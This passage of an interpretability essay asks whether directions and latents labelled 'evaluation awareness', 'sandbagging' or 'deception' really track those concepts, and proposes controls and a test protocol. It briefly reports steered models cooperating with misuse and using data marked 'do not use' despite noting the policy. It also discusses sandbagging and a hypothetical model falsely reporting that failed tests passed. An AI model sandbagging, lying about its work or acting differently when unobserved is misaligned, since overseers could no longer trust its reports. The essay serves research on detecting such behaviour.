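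Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview (2026) using three contrastive directions, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control directions came from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Steering against the three directions increased cooperation with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. No steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic also describes the behavioural changes in Mythos 5 as generally limited.

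By November 2026, reported evaluation awareness had risen, but there was less evidence of how it affected behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. It adds that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness affected a choice, but a judge model infers this from readouts of the audited model's internal state. The inference therefore depends on the readouts being labelled correctly, and no intervention checks it.

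### Does the model recognise tests, or just suspicious text?

The invented scenarios in these audits tend to be odd as well as being tests. A direction that tracks contrived or suspicious text would therefore be active in most of them. Four conversations show where the two labels disagree:

| Conversation | "This is a test" | "This is contrived or suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| An invented blackmail scenario | high | high |
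| An ordinary exam question from a benchmark | high | low |
| A real customer forwards a scam email | low | high |
| A real customer asks for a recipe | low | low |

Comparing invented blackmail scenarios with everyday use involves only the first and last rows, where the labels agree.

The audits of Mythos 5 provide some evidence about the rest. Another Claude model rated each scenario for suspiciousness from 1 to 10. A request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material scored 9 or 10, and a question about money and happiness scored 1. Every measure of evaluation awareness, including the readings along contrastive directions, was higher for the more suspicious scenarios. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the measures track something real. They may well do so, but we would expect the same pattern if the rival label were correct.

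Anthropic's audits based on real coding sessions are more telling, because they are tests but aren't especially odd. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards how likely these transcripts were to be synthetic, it gave them markedly higher ratings than real sessions. Researchers also found more evaluation awareness in the audits using a tool that translates activations into words. But the readings along the contrastive directions were about the same as in real sessions. If the model did recognise these audits as tests, the readings didn't reflect that, which fits the label "suspicious text" better than "evaluation awareness". The evidence isn't conclusive, because asking a model whether it was in a test may make it suspect one.

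The rival label also helps explain the kind of misbehaviour that steering produced. Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios and didn't pursue goals of its own, which is what we would expect of a model that had become less suspicious. But reduced suspicion can't explain everything. With the "Fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, Claude used data marked "do not use" while stating that this violated the policy, so it had evidently noticed that something was wrong.

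The table's third row, real conversations that are as suspicious as the tests, has no evidence. Anthropic says it has no reliable source of comparably high-stakes transcripts from real use. The second row would be much easier to fill, because researchers could measure the same directions on ordinary benchmark questions, which aren't suspicious but which a model can often recognise as tests. For now, "signs that a scenario is artificial or suspicious" is the safer name for most of these directions.

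### Do evaluation latents reveal sandbagging?

If a latent represented evaluation awareness, suppressing it might expose a model that was hiding its abilities from testers. The sandbagging experiment on Llama 3.3 70B was based on this idea, and steering with a latent for Japanese emoticons restored some of the model's lost accuracy. The experimenters picked 15 latents by their automatic labels, including the promising "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", and steered with each at four strengths.

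Some of the latents related to evaluation and sandbagging did better than unrelated ones, but only about as well as latents for expertise or truthfulness. The experimenters had also chosen the unrelated latents by hand rather than at random. They left gibberish out of the accuracy figures, which they acknowledged affected the results, so a steering strength that turned most answers into gibberish could still score well on the rest. Adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model that it was now deployed, not being evaluated, was also effective.

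The larger problem is that Llama did badly because its system prompt told it to. A model told to do badly can do so without believing it is being tested, so even a perfectly labelled evaluation latent might have had no effect. A fairer experiment would use a model that does badly only when it recognises a test, and compare the evaluation latents with a large random sample of latents from the same SAE.

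## Which tests can tell the right label from its rivals?

Comparing evaluation latents with a large random sample of other latents would show whether their effect is unusual, but not whether "evaluation" is the right name for them. A test supports a label only by ruling out particular rival labels, so it helps to ask which other labels would also fit each test's result.

### Would any disturbance do this?

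Random-direction controls rule out the least interesting rival, "any push of this size would do the same". Researchers need them because random directions aren't inert. On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has k/4,096 of its squared length within any given set of k dimensions. Suppose that a model's behaviour is very sensitive to changes in 41 of those dimensions. A random direction has about 1% of its squared length there, so a push of 50 moves the activation by about √0.01 × 50 = 5 within them. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that activation space does contain some catastrophically sensitive directions. (Contrastive directions typically have 1–5% of their squared length along them, so they can do some of the same damage.)

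Even random directions can seem to represent concepts. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steered a model with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the peak activations of real latents. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the paper's selected latents. The other random directions did have a consistent effect, and some brought out themes such as "burdens" or "simplification". Someone who had found one of these directions by another method could easily have given it a label.

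One or two random directions are therefore too few to compare against. The average over many can also mislead, because opposite effects cancel out. Random directions may also produce much of the effect on their own. In Luikham's experiment, they turned 35% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers.

A fair comparison also accounts for how many candidates researchers chose their direction from. If the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution, the largest of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A latent that was the best of 1,000 candidates and beats the average random direction by 3 standard deviations has done no better than chance, so it should be compared with the best of 1,000 random directions.

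Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used two further controls on contrastive directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models. One control scrambles the labels of the examples before computing a direction, which rules out the possibility that any direction built from these texts would have the same effect. The other uses directions that disturb the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text as much as the real direction does, which rules out the possibility that any equally disruptive direction would work. The real directions had substantially larger effects than both controls and than random directions of equal length. None of these controls tests whether the label is right, because a "refusal" direction that really represented danger could beat all three just as easily.

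### Would another latent do this?

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared steering with a refusal latent to steering with a random one. The random latent made refusals almost disappear on both safe and unsafe prompts, while the refusal latent had the opposite effect on unsafe prompts, which supported its label. But if the researchers had been testing a latent labelled "compliance" and seen refusals disappear, they might have taken this as confirmation, even though a random latent had the same effect. Comparing a latent with others from the same dictionary guards against this mistake.

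Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, used this control on latents that supposedly carry personal data. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented clinical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. For each kind of data, at three layers of each model, they chose the latent that most reduced the log-probability of the correct data when suppressed, which gave 36 cases. They suppressed a latent by subtracting twice its contribution to the activation.

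Studies of this kind usually count a fall in log-probability as success. On new examples, 17 of the 36 latents lowered it by at least 0.3, and a fall of 0.3 multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 0.74. Only one latent passed when Lee and colleagues also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens and both effects to be at least five times as large as those of random directions.

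Random directions might be an unfair control because they point away from the region where ordinary activations lie, which alone could disrupt the model. In four of the cases involving names, Lee and colleagues therefore also tried the decoder directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE, with the same strength on the same tokens. The table shows the change in the log-probability of the correct name.

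| Model and layer | Chosen latent | Random directions | 20 other latents (average) | Other latents with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

In these cases the worry about random directions was misplaced, because the other latents lowered the log-probability even more on average than random directions did. Perhaps later layers respond more to decoder directions than to random ones. At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen latent had more than twice the effect of random directions, but the stricter control showed that most other latents would have worked better.

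Only the latent in layer 16 of Llama passed every test. Suppressing it changed scores on three benchmarks by at most one point, while suppressing the Qwen and Gemma latents lowered them by 12 to 34 points. The Llama latent also worked on prompts in Korean and on names in the middle of a sentence, which counts against the label "text after the words 'Patient Name'". But "patients' names" and "people's names" both fit the evidence, and the control can't show which is right.

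A comparison with random groups of latents also cannot show that researchers have misdescribed the effect. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the chosen latents had beaten random groups, but the hallucinations came to light when a judge model marked the answers. On questions about entities the model knew, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

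### What else does the direction change?

A specificity table shows how steering with each of several directions changes each of several behaviours. If "deception" is the right label for what a direction does, steering with it should increase deception more than it increases other behaviours. It should also increase deception more than steering with directions named after rival labels does.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made such a table for 67 behaviours in each of three open models. They computed a contrastive direction for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were named after. They steered with each of these directions at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

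Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per direction. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. A random-direction control would therefore have made nearly all of these directions look specific. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the direction for clearly explaining policies also raised "initiative" by 1.09 points.

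One pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the tables, so "gives fuller answers" is a rival label for many of the directions. But a side effect doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because it may result from the intended change. A model with more initiative, for instance, will offer more examples. To separate "initiative" from "gives fuller answers", researchers could ask the model for one-sentence answers and see whether the direction still increases initiative.

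Cosines between directions are a poor substitute for the table. They explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and no symmetric measure could predict the effects well, because they often differ depending on which of two behaviours you steer. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. So a low cosine between a direction and an "evil persona" direction is weak evidence that steering with the first won't make a model malicious.

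The behaviour names also need checking, because they depend on what the judge model scores as "initiative" or "empathy". A second judge model's scores largely matched the first's, but when one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the judge's scores, agreement between the researcher and the judge reached the study's target for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

Researchers who have a direction for the rival can also split the original direction in two and steer with each part. In the earlier "malice" example, the tone component makes up 36% of the direction's squared length and produces all of the hostility. Gao and colleagues found something similar in directions that followed option letters on multiple-choice questions. They used gradients to find up to 16 dimensions that strongly affect which letter the model prefers. The part of the direction within those dimensions had 15.4% of the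 squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. A label could therefore describe most of a direction correctly but not the part that changes behaviour.

### Is it the concept, or the words that go with it?

The best model for testing "deception" latents comes from research on reasoning. Several studies had identified "reasoning" latents by looking for those that fire more strongly on written-out reasoning than on other text. But written-out reasoning is also full of words like "wait", "let" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, said that a genuine reasoning latent must meet three conditions:

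- It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning.
- It keeps firing when somebody rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

They also give a reason to expect failures. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1. It also contains the substance of the reasoning, with the same total strength but spread over 100 perpendicular directions, at 0.1 along each. If the SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks every component by 0.2 and stops at zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and the substance vanishes. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the same could happen with deception, since lies vary widely in content while phrases like "trust me" recur.

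Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each latent, they found the tokens on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few, typically three, into ordinary text.

Inserting the tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents, depending on the combination. The threshold was low, since a latent counted if its activation rose by 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective of several insertion methods. With a threshold of 0.8, the range was 23% to 66% for the three models studied most closely. The result shows that a few words can be enough to raise a latent's activation where there is no reasoning. Some of these latents may still respond mainly to reasoning, since "therefore" is a good sign of it.

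For the latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They tested up to 20 latents per combination, 248 in total. Gemini examined the texts that activated a latent, guessed what it detected, and wrote two kinds of text:

- **False alarms:** texts that fit the guess but contain no reasoning. These counted if the latent reached more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning.
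- **Misses:** rewordings of the reasoning that had activated the latent most. These counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. In the paper's illustration, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates a latent because the complaint opens with "Okay", while a proof that begins by assuming x is rational does not activate it.

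None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". This is strong evidence against the label "fires on reasoning and only on reasoning", but weaker evidence against "fires mostly on reasoning", because the procedure looks for a few failures and doesn't measure how common they are. Even a broadly correct label might fail this test. For example, the latent that fired on both "coffee" and "coffin" would give a false alarm on text that mentions a coffin. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that models spread reasoning over many latents.

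They also ran a small steering test, amplifying three of the top latents in Gemma 3 12B. They describe the results as minimal changes or slight losses in accuracy, but some of the losses were large. One latent cut accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, when guessing among the four options would give 25%. A model that does worse than guessing has more likely stopped giving usable answers than lost the ability to reason, though someone who believed the "reasoning" label could have presented the drop as proof that the latent controls reasoning.

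All three conditions apply to "deception" latents with little change. Researchers can insert "secretly", "pretend" and "trust me" into honest messages. They can also have a language model write honest texts that activate the latent, and reword lies to sound like routine office email. Deception allows a cleaner test than reasoning does, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker knows. The same statement, "The tests passed", can follow a log in which the tests passed or one in which they failed. If the label "deception" is right, the latent should fire more strongly in the second case.

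### Does a matching latent do anything?

Researchers who already have a direction for a concept, perhaps from a probe, sometimes give the concept's name to the SAE latent whose direction is most similar. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this shortcut in a tiny artificial network where the right answers are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. Bal then switched on one feature at a time to see whether the matching latent fired, and measured how removing the latent or forcing it on changed the network's output.

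In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a match. But two of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, even though the cosines were above 0.999. In a poorer SAE, this happened with 3 of 18 matches. (The abstract gives a figure of 77% for a poor SAE, but this comes from an earlier run and includes matches that fell short of 0.9.)

Both failures in the good SAE occurred because the network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single latent for each pair. Latent 78, for example, fired whenever feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because latents can't fire negatively. Removing the latent therefore had no effect on feature 8, but pushing it below zero raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

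An early version of Bal's code hid this effect because it always pushed latents upwards, even when the match was with the opposite direction. In one test, this pushed the feature's output from zero to below zero. The network's last step turns negative outputs into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Once Bal corrected the sign, the same test showed a positive effect.

Behaviour scores can hide effects in the same way. If a model never lies on the test prompts, steering it away from lying leaves the rate of lying at zero, and the direction seems to have no effect. Researchers should therefore steer both ways along the direction, on prompts where the model lies some of the time. But pushing a "deception" latent below zero might produce an unrelated concept represented by the opposite direction, rather than honesty.

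The exact rates from such a small network won't apply to language models, but Bal also ran a first check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a researcher interested only in cryptography might have called it a cryptography latent.

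### A worked protocol for "deception"

Suppose that a team has a latent labelled "deception". It fires on the lies of villains in stories, and raising it makes a model say sinister things that aren't true. The team first writes down three rival labels that fit this evidence equally well: "villainous character", "provocative tone" and "deceit as a topic". It then looks for cases where the labels disagree:

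- **Calm lie:** the model says in a neutral tone that its code passed the tests. The log shows that they failed, and nobody told the model to lie.
- **Honest villain:** the model plays a courteous poisoner who truthfully tells a detective which glass is poisoned.
- **Provocative truth:** the model tells a user that their business plan is a joke and will bankrupt them by spring. The accounts in the prompt show that it will.
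- **Scam lesson:** the model politely explains how phishing emails fool people.

Each text needs a partner that differs as little as possible except in the property being tested. For the calm lie, the reply stays the same but the log now shows that the tests passed. The poisoner becomes a host pointing out which glass contains nuts, the warning about the business plan becomes polite, and the lesson becomes one about how email reaches its recipient.

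With 100 pairs of each kind, the team measures how often the latent fires more strongly on the text than on its partner, counting ties as half. If the latent doesn't distinguish them, the result should be about 50%, with a standard error of at most 5 points. Before looking at any results, the team decides to count anything above 80% as "high" and anything from 40% to 60% as "no difference". The labels then predict:

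| Test | "Deception" | "Villainous character" | "Provocative tone" | "Deceit as a topic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm lie | high | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Honest villain | no difference | high | no difference | no difference |
| Provocative truth | no difference | no difference | high | no difference |
| Scam lesson | no difference | no difference | no difference | high |
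| Raise the latent after failed tests | model says they passed | model sounds sinister, whether or not it lies | model reports the failure rudely | model starts discussing fraud |

The evidence would favour "deception" over all three rivals if the latent were high only on calm lies, and if raising it made the model falsely report success in an ordinary tone. The test in the last row measures whether the model lies, whereas the banana control measured whether it mentioned a topic. The team should repeat the last row's test with 100 other latents from the same SAE, and with directions computed from villains' speeches and provocative answers. The answers also have to stay coherent, unlike those in which the disclaimers vanished because the model was repeating itself.

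If the latent were instead high only on honest villains, "villainous character" would be a better label. If it were high on both calm lies and honest villains, it might represent wrongdoing in general or carry two concepts. If it were high on calm lies but raising it made the model lecture about fraud, it would need separate input and output descriptions. If it showed no difference anywhere, the team should try lies about other subjects before dropping the label, because a narrower latent may have absorbed lies about code.

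To find out whether the model relies on the latent when it lies, the team would still have to remove the latent while the model tells calm lies and see whether it becomes more honest.

### Rivals nobody listed

Even a perfect result would not rule out any rival label that predicts the same pattern. One such rival is "departs from the facts in the prompt", which also fitted Luikham's results. It predicts a high result for the calm lie, no difference in the other three cases, and a false report of success when the team raises the latent. Testing an honest mistake would distinguish this label from "deception", but the team would add that case only if someone had already thought of the rival.

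Ruling out the listed rivals makes both the label and any unlisted rivals more probable. Suppose the team starts with 40% confidence in "deception", 15% in each of the three listed rivals, and 15% in something it hasn't thought of. If the results rule out the three listed rivals and fit the other two possibilities equally well, confidence in "deception" rises to 40/55, or about 73%, and confidence in something else rises from 15% to about 27%.

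The team can lengthen its list by showing people or language models texts sampled from the latent's whole range of activation, without the label, and asking what the texts have in common. This won't help with a property that has no name in any human language, because nobody can write a prompt that separates "deception" from something they can't describe.
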